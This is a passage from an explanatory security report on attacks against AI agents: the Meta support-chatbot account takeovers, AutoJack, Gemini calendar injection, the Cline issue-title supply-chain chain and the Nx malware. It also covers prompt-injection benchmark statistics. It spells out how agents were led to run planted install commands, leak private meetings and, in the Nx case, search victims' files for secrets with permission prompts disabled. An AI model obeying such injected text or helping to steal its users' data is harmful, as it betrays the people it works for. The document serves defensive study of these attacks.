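On the day of the discovery, Meta disabled the tool and cancelled all the reset links the faulty code had generated. It also made the users of every account that might be affected authenticate again and told them to reset their passwords. It promised to repair the email check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that people were still losing access two days later, and that members of Telegram groups claimed the method still worked. Those reports don't establish that the flaw was still open, since some owners may have been late to notice an earlier takeover. Dagens PS's *Hackare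 fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton* reports that by September Meta was planning to bring the same function to more countries.

### What the attackers' videos show

The accounts of a conversation with a chatbot come from journalists and from the attackers, who shared videos and screenshots on Telegram. Meta's notices don't mention one. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* was among the first reports. Schneier on Security's *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026) quotes a description of one video, in which the attacker first used a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to appear near the victim and avoid Instagram's automatic protections. The attacker then asked Meta's support assistant in a chat to add a new email address to the victim's account. The assistant sent a code to that address. When the attacker typed the code into the chat, a button for resetting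 the password appeared.

The code proved that the attacker could read the new mailbox, which the attacker had chosen, but not that the attacker owned the Instagram account.

Krebs on Security (2026) reports that intruders posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. The intruders also claimed to have taken short usernames with a combined resale value of more than $500,000.

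The press accounts don't fully match the notices. Meta describes a reset link sent by email, whereas the video shows a code followed by a button. These could be two descriptions of one mechanism or two ways to exploit the same missing check. The accounts also conflict on two-factor authentication. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* said the attackers had bypassed it entirely. Meta says the attackers could log in only where the owner had not turned it on, and Krebs on Security reports that the attackers said their method failed against accounts that used it. Meta and the attackers have little reason to coordinate their stories, so The Decoder's early report is probably wrong.

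In the exchange that 404 Media published, the attacker gave a username, asked the chatbot to link a new email address and offered to send the code. A real owner who had lost access to an old mailbox might write the same thing. If that exchange is typical, the attackers simply made a false claim of ownership and the system didn't check it, although many headlines said they had "tricked" the chatbot.

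### Did the AI make the difference?

Meta maintains that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug lay in "a separate code path". A good argument for this is that if the recovery service were a plain web form missing the same check, an attacker could enter a username and an email address and receive the link without any language model. Meta also plans to repair the check, not the model. But the company has an interest in this account, since it had announced in March that it was "rigorously testing" its AI support systems.

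Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* argues that Meta's explanation leaves out the support worker. A person who saw a stranger redirecting a celebrity's recovery email would have sensed something was wrong and refused. On this view, companies never wrote many of their authorization rules into software because they relied on the judgement of the people who handled requests. If an agent takes over that job, the check disappears even though the code hasn't changed. Hardy's compiler failed in a similar way, when correct code acquired a new permission.

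The argument assumes that such a person was there, which is doubtful at Instagram. Krebs on Security quotes a security blog's complaint that recovering an account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Joins Bipartisan Coalition Calling on Meta to Protect User Accounts* (2024) reports that complaints about lockouts from social media accounts rose from 50 in 2022 to 185 in 2023, as users struggled to get help from Meta. The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) says the same coalition asked Meta to assign more staff to account takeovers. And Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, says attackers already talk support employees into giving them access to other people's accounts.

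But a slow, understaffed process can hold attackers back even if the people in it show little judgement, because someone who has to wait weeks for each reply can't easily steal thousands of accounts. The main safeguard the assistant removed may have been this delay rather than human judgement.

Stack Overflow's proposed fix also shows how hard it would be to write a clerk's discretion into code. The software would confirm that the requester has logged in as the account's owner. That works for most account changes, but people use account recovery because they can't log in. Meta's check on the email address doesn't require a login, but it blocks an owner who has also lost access to the old mailbox. To help that owner, a person or a program has to weigh other evidence of identity, which an attacker can try to fake.

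The history of the faulty code would help show how much the AI contributed. If an ordinary form or a staff console had used the code safely before March, the tool gave attackers a new way to reach an old bug. Meta says that disabling the tool removed the vulnerable code path from production, which suggests that nothing else depended on it. In that case, Meta may have written the code for the tool, and the tool may not have replaced a human check.

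Records of how support staff had handled similar requests would test the argument about discretion more directly. If staff usually refused to send a reset link to an unfamiliar address, replacing them removed a protection. The chat logs would show whether the assistant ever refused and whether attackers had to persuade it. It would also help to know whether the model could see the address on file, because if it couldn't, it would have missed the mismatch even with excellent judgement.

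Meta's notices point to a missing authorization check as the direct cause of the takeovers, but they don't establish how many would have happened through a system without AI. The Stack Overflow article mostly agrees about the cause, calling the failure "an ordinary engineering gap".

### AutoJack and the trusted machine

An agent can also have authority because of where it runs, as the TicketOracle assistant did. Many developer tools include small services that accept requests without a password from the computer they run on, on the assumption that every program there is under the developer's control. An agent that browses the web undermines this assumption because it runs on the developer's computer and opens pages written by strangers.

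The AutoGen Studio flaw mentioned earlier is an example. It combined three weaknesses in a local service that started MCP servers. Microsoft named the technique for exploiting it AutoJack.

- The service checked where a connection came from and accepted only those labelled as local. When a person visits a malicious website, the browser labels the page's requests with the name of that site, so the service would refuse them. Microsoft reports that requests from a page in the agent's browser passed the check.
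- The service required no login. AutoGen Studio's general login check skipped MCP connections because its designers expected the MCP code to do its own checking, and that code didn't. A developer who turned on logins therefore protected the rest of the application but not this service.
- The connection request itself named the program to start. The service ran whatever it named, without checking that it was an MCP server.

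Microsoft explains the origin check less clearly than any other step. A browser normally labels a request with the site that served the page, whether a person or an agent is using the browser. Microsoft ran its demonstration on a single workstation and doesn't make clear why a browser would label a request from a page on the open web as local.

In the demonstration, a user asked an agent to summarize a web page. The agent opened the page, a script on it contacted the local service, and the service started the calculator under the developer's account. A real attacker could have started any program the developer had permission to run. The model didn't need to follow the attacker's instructions, since the script ran as soon as the page opened. Better resistance to prompt injection would help if an attacker used planted text to send the agent to the page, but not if the user supplied the address.

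If Microsoft is right about the origin check, the attack depended on the agent, because the same page would have failed in the developer's own browser. But few people were exposed. The affected component was never in a release on Python's main package index (PyPI), so only developers who built AutoGen Studio from source during a limited period had it.

The repaired service no longer takes the program's name from the connection request. Instead, the application stores the program's details in advance under a random identifier, and the connection request must include an identifier that the service recognises. MCP requests also go through the normal login check. The identifier works somewhat like one of Hardy's capabilities, since a caller who doesn't have it can't get access by naming a program.

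### An invitation that exposed a calendar

An attacker can use an agent's permissions to expose data without running any program. The Hacker News reports that Miggo Security researchers found such a flaw in Google's Gemini assistant, which could read and edit a user's Google Calendar. An attacker sent the user an invitation with instructions hidden in its description. When the user later asked an ordinary question, such as whether they had any meetings on Tuesday, Gemini read the invitation along with the rest of the calendar. It then created a new event with a summary of the user's private meetings in its description, and gave the user a harmless answer.

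Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could see the new event and read the summary of the meetings. The attacker's own permissions only allowed sending an invitation, and Calendar's privacy settings would have blocked a direct request for the same meetings. Google has since fixed the flaw.

The FailMed AI repair would not have helped here. Gemini was acting in the calendar owner's session, with the owner's permissions, so a check on the user's identity would have passed. But answering a question about Tuesday's meetings only requires permission to read the calendar. If Gemini had been unable to create events while answering, the hidden instruction could not have used a new event to send the summary out.

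## How often can attackers take control of today's agents?

The calendar attack worked because Gemini followed instructions in a stranger's invitation. Recent models usually ignore such instructions. Researchers measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches a stated goal. The rates published in 2026 range from 0% to 94%, partly because the models differ and partly because the tests give the attacker different goals, numbers of tries and defences to beat.

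### How AgentDojo keeps score

Many of today's tests follow *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), which puts an agent in a simulated workplace with working tools. A payment tool, for example, changes the balance of a pretend account. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes AgentDojo's four settings as a bank, a set of travel booking systems, a team's Slack channels, and an office with email, calendar and cloud storage.

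Each AgentDojo test pairs a user's ordinary request with an attacker's goal. The user might ask the agent to summarize unread emails and forward the summary to a team leader, while the attacker wants the user's calendar sent to an outside server. AgentDojo puts the attacker's text where a stranger's text would normally appear, such as the body of an email. When the agent finishes, ordinary code checks the simulated workplace to see whether the calendar was sent. This avoids relying on another model's judgement and catches damage the agent doesn't mention, which TicketOracle's scoring could miss.

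AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's goal as though the user had asked for it. If the agent can't complete the task even then, its failure to carry out the attack isn't evidence that it is secure.

The original version had 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases, so an attack that reached its goal in 63 cases would have a success rate of about 10%. Testers also need to record whether the agent completes the user's task, because an agent that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of 0%. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) gives an example from experiments on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. A detector called PromptGuard discarded every email or document that looked suspicious, including any data the agent needed. Under one attack, it blocked slightly more injections than another defence, but the agent completed the user's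 task only 16.19% of the time.

AgentDojo's first attacks were relatively simple, as the paper itself acknowledges, so a low score against them no longer means much. Older tests wear out in this way quite quickly. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company retires two of its own earlier injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model's safety tests.)

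### One model, several numbers

An attack's success rate can depend heavily on the setting in which the agent works. In February 2026, Anthropic published tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in which an attack failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a constrained coding environment. VentureBeat reports that when the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Neither test used safeguards outside the model.

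Such safeguards, like classifiers that screen what the agent reads, can make just as large a difference. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser with thinking on, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts with the safeguards off and 0.5% with them on, according to VentureBeat. The lower rate may not apply to agents that companies build on the model without these safeguards.

Those two percentages are calculated per attempt. Anthropic also calculates results per scenario, and counts a scenario as broken if at least one attempt in it succeeds. This measure is stricter, because one success breaks a scenario even if every other attempt fails.

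Finally, a test may use a fixed list of attacks or let the attacker adapt to the model's responses. Cisco's researchers used both methods to measure how readily 15 closed models would give harmful answers. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% when the attacker could adapt over a conversation. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite's rate fell to about 8%, the lowest adaptive rate in the group. The researchers attacked the models directly rather than hijacking agents, so these percentages don't apply to the support agent. But the two methods ranked the models differently, so a buyer who saw only the single-prompt results could have chosen a model more vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

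### Figures from 2026

Much of the evidence covering several developers' models comes from Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University. It runs public contests in which people attack anonymized models for prizes, then turns the attacks into benchmarks. Staff of the UK government's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), which describes a large public contest on indirect injection. Gray Swan (2026) says that it funds its public evaluations itself and controls their findings, although it also does private testing for AI labs and developed 12 of its newest benchmarks with Nvidia.

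The table includes results from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, which Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes, and from OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. The December figures are Gray Swan's own, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. "Within 15 tries" means at least one of 15 attempts succeeded.

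| Test | Model | Tries | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan attacks, in Anthropic's July card | Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 0.2% | Schneier on Security |
| The same | Claude Opus 5 | Within 15 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| The same | Claude Opus 4.8 | Within 15 | 5.5% | Schneier on Security |
| The same | GPT-5.6 Sol | Within 15 | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, in OpenAI's September card | GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | Within 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
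| The same | GPT-5.6 Sol | Within 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| Gray Swan's public tracker, December | Gemini 4 Argon | Within 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| The same | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Within 15 | 94.3% | iAfrica |

Only rows from the same test are comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's, probably because OpenAI's used a later selection of attacks. The table therefore doesn't show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra.

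Even closely related models can rank differently from one test to another. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 versions, compared with 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. On the Gray Swan attacks in Anthropic's card, Sol was the most resistant of the three.

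These percentages don't measure how likely a given company's agent is to be compromised. Gray Swan selected its attacks from contests in which people were trying hard to win, so a typical hostile email is probably weaker. But a determined attacker would adapt to the model being attacked, which a fixed set of attacks can't do.

Contest results have a different bias, because they depend on who enters. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in its November 2026 contest, the success rate per attempt across 24 models ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates may not measure hijacking alone, because Gray Swan's contests collect both injections and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) found that only about 2% of the distinct submissions to two earlier public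 contests achieved their goal. This low rate is limited reassurance, because the failures include beginners' experiments and early drafts of attacks that later worked.

### What a low rate is worth after many tries

Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1%, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If p is 0.1%, the chance is still about 10%.

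Real attempts are rarely independent, though. In Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have risen to 38% within ten and 99% within 100.

The most likely reason is that 4.7% is an average over easy and hard scenarios. Suppose half of the scenarios were impossible to break and attacks on the other half worked 9.4% of the time. The average for one try would still be 4.7%, but after 100 tries the attacker would have broken nearly all of the weak half and none of the strong half, for a total of about 50%. The average customer would then be safer than the formula suggests. Customers with agents in the weak half would be less safe, because a persistent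 attacker would almost certainly succeed, and they couldn't tell from the average which half they were in.

Repeating an attack can also be useless. If a developer has turned down the randomness in a model's answers, sending the same text 100 times mostly produces the same response, so the attacker gains little over trying once. The company may also notice the first few attempts and block the sender.

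The formula can instead underestimate the risk when attackers learn from their attempts. Someone who sees which attempts nearly worked can improve the next one, so the hundredth try may be far more dangerous than the first. An attacker can also rent access to the same model, build a rough copy of the shop's agent, and practise on it in private. The shop might then receive a single ticket that took 500 attempts to write. Limiting tickets per customer would not prevent this practice, but an attack that works on the copy may fail if the real agent has different tools or instructions.

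### When the attacker adapts

Most defences look effective until someone designs an attack specifically for them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with such attacks. Some of the defences add wording to the prompt to mark off untrusted text. Others retrain the model, screen text with a separate detector, or plant a secret check in the prompt to reveal whether the model has strayed from its task. The original papers reported attack success rates close to zero for most of the defences, typically against fixed lists of known attacks.

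In the researchers' automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed attack texts, tried them on the defended system, scored how close each came to the goal, and used the best to write the next batch. Against a detector, for example, this process can search for wording that the detector classifies as harmless but the model still follows. The researchers ran versions of it with three search techniques (gradient descent, reinforcement learning and random search), and also used human attackers. The researchers beat most of the 12 defences more than 90% of the time.

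An outsider might succeed less than 90% of the time against a shop's support agent, because the researchers had generous budgets and gradient descent requires access to a model's internal values, which customers of a commercial model don't have. But the result makes a near-zero score hard to trust if the attacker in the test never reacted to the defence. Heaton (2026) describes a more recent case in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*. A commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent recorded an attack success rate of 0.00% over 72 scenarios, run ten times each. One researcher's targeted attack then worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample.

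Later defences have done better against adaptive attackers. Help Net Security describes PIPETTE, a defence from researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH that trains an agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks on AgentDojo then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their text over around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen because simple attacks worked on them against an unprotected model. The protected version of Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, 64.95% against 61.86%, so the defence didn't work by making the model refuse them.

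This result is much better than those in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but they aren't directly comparable. The PIPETTE experiments used small models, a few hundred tries and only 40 hard tasks, and the attackers still got in.

### Can training make a model immune?

According to Infosecurity Magazine, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre concludes that prompt injection "may never be fully mitigated as a category", because a model, unlike a database, has no built-in boundary between instructions and data for a fix to enforce. He thinks defenders should concentrate on reducing its impact.

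The strongest argument for training is that, even without a built-in boundary, it can make successful attacks too rare and too difficult to matter. The trend supports this. On the same Gray Swan attacks, the success rate within 15 tries fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, which came out about two months later. OpenAI's rate fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios.

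Developers have also automated the search for weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack its other models, so that it can find weaknesses and train them away before release. If this attacker improves along with the models it tests, each generation will train against stronger attacks than the last. Defenders also benefit from scale, since developers can use a trick that one tester finds to train a model that thousands of companies will use.

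OpenAI's tests may overstate this progress, because the company uses GPT-Red both to train its models and to test them. On the GPT-Red tests of indirect injection, the failure rate fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra, a factor of about 18. On Gray Swan's attacks, which came from outside OpenAI, the failure rate within 15 tries fell only by a factor of about three. Converting that to a rate per try, assuming the tries are independent, raises the factor only to about 3.5. Part of the larger gain may therefore come from the models learning GPT-Red's style of attack.

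The PIPETTE researchers saw something similar in a controlled comparison. Two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, tried to hijack Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against three new attacks on the 40 hard tasks. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection was hijacked on 19 tasks and the other on 11. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers think the larger collection mostly contained rewordings of a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. A vendor's claim to have trained its agent on thousands of attacks is therefore weak evidence of security unless the vendor also shows how varied the attacks were.

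It is unclear how many kinds of injection developers must defend against. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^250 different texts of 50 tokens, far too many to test. But nearly all of these are gibberish, and the two researchers hypothesize that effective injections rely on just six mechanisms, such as disguising where the text came from or supplying a reason to comply. If they are right, developers could train models systematically against each mechanism, and immunity would seem more achievable. They also found that common agent benchmarks don't test the full range of these mechanisms, and underrepresent ones that attackers favoured in LLMail-Inject, one of the two earlier contests. Attackers also keep changing their style. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, warned that they now use long, code-like passages that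 models mistake for genuine instructions.

The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. David C's claim is about guarantees, so a success rate of zero in 129 scenarios doesn't contradict it. Even if 2% of all such scenarios were breakable, a random sample of 129 would contain no breakable ones about 7% of the time. The case for training rests on attack success rates, which have clearly fallen. It is still unclear whether they can fall far enough for an agent that can, say, move a company's money. The most useful evidence would come from testing several model generations against new human attackers, with the same number of tries for each attacker. Until then, a company that gives an agent that kind of access has to assume that an attack will occasionally succeed.

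### Injections on the live web

Tests show what happens after an agent reads hostile text, but there is little evidence on how often agents encounter it. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. At that rate, an agent that opened 1,000 random pages a day would encounter one about every 100 days. Damianakis and Psounis also cite Google's finding that malicious injections on the web rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

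Agents and attackers both favor some pages over others, though, so one injection in a popular code repository or a widely read product review could reach more agents than thousands on abandoned websites. A scan of the public web also misses emails, calendar invitations and support tickets, which carried several of the attacks described earlier.

Both figures count planted text, which is only an attempt. The text does harm only if it reaches an agent, the model follows it, any safeguards miss it, and the agent has a tool and permissions worth abusing. A successful theft may leave little trace, as in EchoLeak, where the victim would have seen at most a broken picture. There could therefore be many more real incidents than recorded ones, but a count of injected pages can't show how many more.

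## How does one compromised agent reach thousands of machines?

Most of the attacks described so far harm the person or company whose agent reads the hostile text. A hijacked agent can harm many more people if it can change something they trust, such as a software update. Security engineers call this a supply-chain attack. On 17 February 2026, somebody published an unauthorized version of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool. It was downloaded about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it. Eight days earlier, a security researcher had publicly explained how an outsider could take over Cline's releases by filing a bug report with a specially written title.

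### From an issue title to a release

Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an "issue", a public bug report or request. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes a route from such an issue to Cline's users.

On 21 December 2025, Cline added an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 to read and respond to each new issue. The agent ran in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs called workflows on temporary machines. Any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue. Its tools included a shell, which let it run any command on its machine, although sorting issues requires little more than reading files and posting replies.

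The workflow pasted the issue's title straight into the agent's prompt. Khan wrote a title that looked like an error message and told the agent to install a helper package before continuing. Installing a package can automatically run a script included in it, so the attacker's code would run before the model could inspect it.

At this point the attacker would control a temporary machine with few permissions. The workflow could read Cline's code and edit issues, but not change the code. The only secret the attacker could reach directly was the key Cline used to pay for Claude. Someone who reviewed only the agent's permissions might have thought it was fairly safe.

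An attacker could get around those permissions through the build cache. Building Cline requires many third-party packages, and GitHub lets workflows store them in a cache so that the next build is faster. Workflows on a project's main branch share this cache, even if some never use it. The programmer Simon Willison explains that Cline's issue workflow and its nightly release workflow stored their packages under the same name.

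A workflow can't overwrite an entry in the cache, and the agent's credentials didn't allow it to delete one. But GitHub removes the least recently used entries when a cache grows beyond 10 GB, and since November 2025 it has done so immediately instead of once a day. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub removed the genuine packages, and then store altered ones under the same names.

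Every night at about 2 a.m. UTC, the release workflow built and published a test version of Cline. It would load the altered packages and run the attacker's code on a machine that held the publishing credentials. The production release workflow didn't use the cache, but the nightly workflow's credentials could publish production versions too. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tie credentials to a publisher, and Cline published both versions under the same identity. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, both versions of Cline's command-line tool shared a single package.

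### What Khan showed and what Cline confirmed

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private reporting system and by email |
| 8 January, 18 January and 7 February | Khan tries again to reach Cline |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly releases fail in an unusual way |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings, and Cline removes the agent and starts replacing credentials |
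| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan they have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline |
| 11 February | Cline says it has replaced all its publishing credentials |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Somebody publishes version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool |
| 17 February, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, and marks 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later |

Khan tested only the start of the chain. He copied Cline's repository, ran the agent with his own key, and found that Claude executed the planted install command in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. For the later steps, he relied on Cline's public workflow files and on cache techniques that had worked for him in other projects. He did not try any of this on Cline's real releases.

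Cline confirmed much of the rest in *Post-mortem*, where Rizwan (2026) describes the same chain from the issue title to the publishing credentials and accepts that Cline was vulnerable to it. He also explains why a credential was still usable eight days after Khan's disclosure. Cline had deleted the wrong npm token, and npm's management page showed no active tokens when Cline checked it, even though the exposed token was still active.

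Neither account establishes how the intruder got the token. Rizwan describes what an attacker could have done with the agent, and then what somebody did with the token on 17 February. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says the method of theft has not been publicly confirmed, but Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says the unknown actor "exploited the same flaw".

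Snyk is probably right, but the evidence is circumstantial. The failed nightly releases showed a distinctive trace of a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had published, so somebody had probably tampered with the cache. The nightly workflow would also have exposed the token used on 17 February. Khan considers the issue agent the most obvious way in, but he says it is unclear how the intruder got in. The agent's logs could settle the question if they show an issue with a hostile title followed by an unexpected install command.

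Attackers don't need an AI agent to get into a build cache. In May 2026, an attacker poisoned the cache of TanStack, a collection of popular web development libraries, by opening a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. According to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the attack led to malicious versions of its packages being published, which an outside researcher noticed within 26 minutes. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026) puts the number of affected packages at 42.

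Measured against TanStack, Cline's agent added a new and easy way for outsiders to enter the release process. Khan says that attackers could previously reach such systems only through code contributions, a maintainer's account or a known kind of attack on build pipelines. Rizwan writes that giving a model a shell while it handles untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". But the agent had no part in turning one stolen token into thousands of downloads. npm would have distributed the package just as widely if the intruder had stolen the token in some other way.

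### Why the harm was low

Version 2.3.0 contained the same program as the previous release, byte for byte, but had a new version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Rizwan calls the impact on users low, and GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) rates the severity low. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, a software security company, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), agrees because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service.

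The download figure comes from the security company StepSecurity, as reported in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. The number of affected machines may be well below 4,000, since automated build systems often download the same package repeatedly.

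The harm was low mainly because of what the intruder chose to install. The added script could have installed anything else with the permissions of whoever ran it. The editor extension was a much bigger target than the command-line tool. Cline had recently celebrated 5 million installs, and editors can update extensions automatically. Cline successfully replaced the extension's credentials on 9 February, but if the anonymous sender was telling the truth, an outsider had obtained a credential for OpenVSX, one of the extension's two marketplaces, while it may still have worked. Cline's audit found no unauthorized version of the extension in either marketplace.

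### Seven stages of an attack

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to compare cases like this one. It defines promptware as malware that starts with a prompt and exploits an application's language model. It divides such attacks into seven stages, adapted from the "kill chain" that security analysts use to describe conventional break-ins. An attack can skip or combine stages. The paper's cases run to January 2026 and don't include Cline, but the stages are a fairly good fit for the route Khan described.

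| Stage | Meaning | In the Cline chain |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile instructions enter the model's input | The agent reads the issue title |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something it would normally refuse | Hardly needed, since the agent could already install packages |
| Reconnaissance | The prompt makes the model look for targets | Not needed, since Cline's workflow files were public |
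| Persistence | The attack outlasts a single run | Altered packages stay in the cache |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions over time | Not needed |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other systems or users | The altered packages reach the nightly release workflow |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets what they wanted | Publishing credentials, and then a release |

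Only the first two rows depend on the model's behaviour. Once the agent runs the install command, ordinary code carries out the remaining steps. Brodt and colleagues note that an attack which reaches remote code execution can begin a second, conventional kill chain. A defence can therefore limit the damage without stopping the injection. If Cline's release workflow had ignored the shared cache, an attacker could still have hijacked the agent but would have been confined to a temporary machine.

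Lateral movement determines how many people an attack reaches. Brodt and colleagues say it lets one injection compromise many systems instead of just one. They also found fewer defences designed for this stage than for the first two stages.

### Nx and the assistants already installed

In the Cline chain, the agent lets the attacker into the release process. In an attack on Nx, a popular set of tools for building software, the attacker already controlled the releases and used AI agents on the victims' machines to look for valuable files.

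The attack began in August 2025, when somebody stole an npm token through a vulnerable GitHub workflow and published malicious versions of Nx packages. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that the malware collected GitHub tokens, npm tokens and environment variables (settings that often contain passwords) from each machine. It then posted them in a public repository under the victim's GitHub account. The malware didn't need AI for these steps.

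The malware also checked for the AI command-line tools Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with an option meant to turn off permission requests and asked it to list files that might contain something valuable. In effect, the malware used an agent that the victim had already installed, logged in to and paid for.

This worked much less often than headlines about AI-powered malware might suggest.

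- About half of the victims had at least one of the tools. Some of those tools couldn't run because they had run out of credit, had faulty credentials or still needed approval for the option that skipped permissions.
- Claude refused the request almost a quarter of the time. Gemini refused less often, but its default restriction to the current project folder blocked almost a quarter of its searches.
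- In many other cases, the tool searched only Nx's own folder, and the malware published 14 or 15 harmless files from it.

Wiz found that the AI part of the attack succeeded in stealing data in under a quarter of cases. It stole about 20,000 files, which contained fewer than 100 distinct working secrets, mostly for AI services and cloud platforms. The whole attack leaked more than 2,000 verified secrets, so AI accounted for roughly 5% of them at most, and conventional code for nearly all the rest. These figures come from a sample of over 1,000 of the more than 1,700 users whose secrets the malware published. Wiz considers the sample representative.

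The attacker rewrote the request at least twice during the attack. One version claimed the assistant was carrying out an authorized security test, which made refusals more common. An ordinary script that searched for well-known file names would have been more predictable. Wiz thinks attackers may accept this unreliability because AI makes malware more flexible and possibly harder to detect.

The later damage didn't depend on AI either. The attacker used the leaked GitHub tokens to publish more than 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts. Almost 90% of the leaked tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had removed the repositories that exposed them. Cancelling the tokens sooner would probably have prevented more harm than making the AI tools refuse every request.

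These results are for the assistants of August 2025. The success rate could have risen or fallen since then, because a more capable assistant might search more thoroughly if it accepted the request, but might also recognise the request as theft more often.

### Malicious tools and libraries

An attacker can also reach agents through the software they are built from. The npm package postmark-mcp was an MCP server that let agents send email through the mail service Postmark. After a series of harmless versions, its publisher released one in September 2025 that secretly copied every outgoing email to an outside address. The agents used the tool correctly and their owners had given it permission to send email, so the attack didn't need prompt injection.

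LiteLLM is a Python library that many agents use to send requests to models from different companies. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions that stole credentials from the machines that installed them. This is ordinary theft through a software update. Most of the added risk comes from the number of secrets kept in one place, because developers often give LiteLLM access keys for several AI services, and one bad update could expose them all.

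### Worms that hide in agents' settings

A worm is malware that copies itself from system to system without the attacker directing each step. According to heise online, the security company Socket traced a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud back to 29 April 2026 and considered it the apparent source of the TanStack attack. Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* (2026) links the worm to a group called TeamPCP and reports more than 170 compromised packages on npm and PyPI from 11 May onward.

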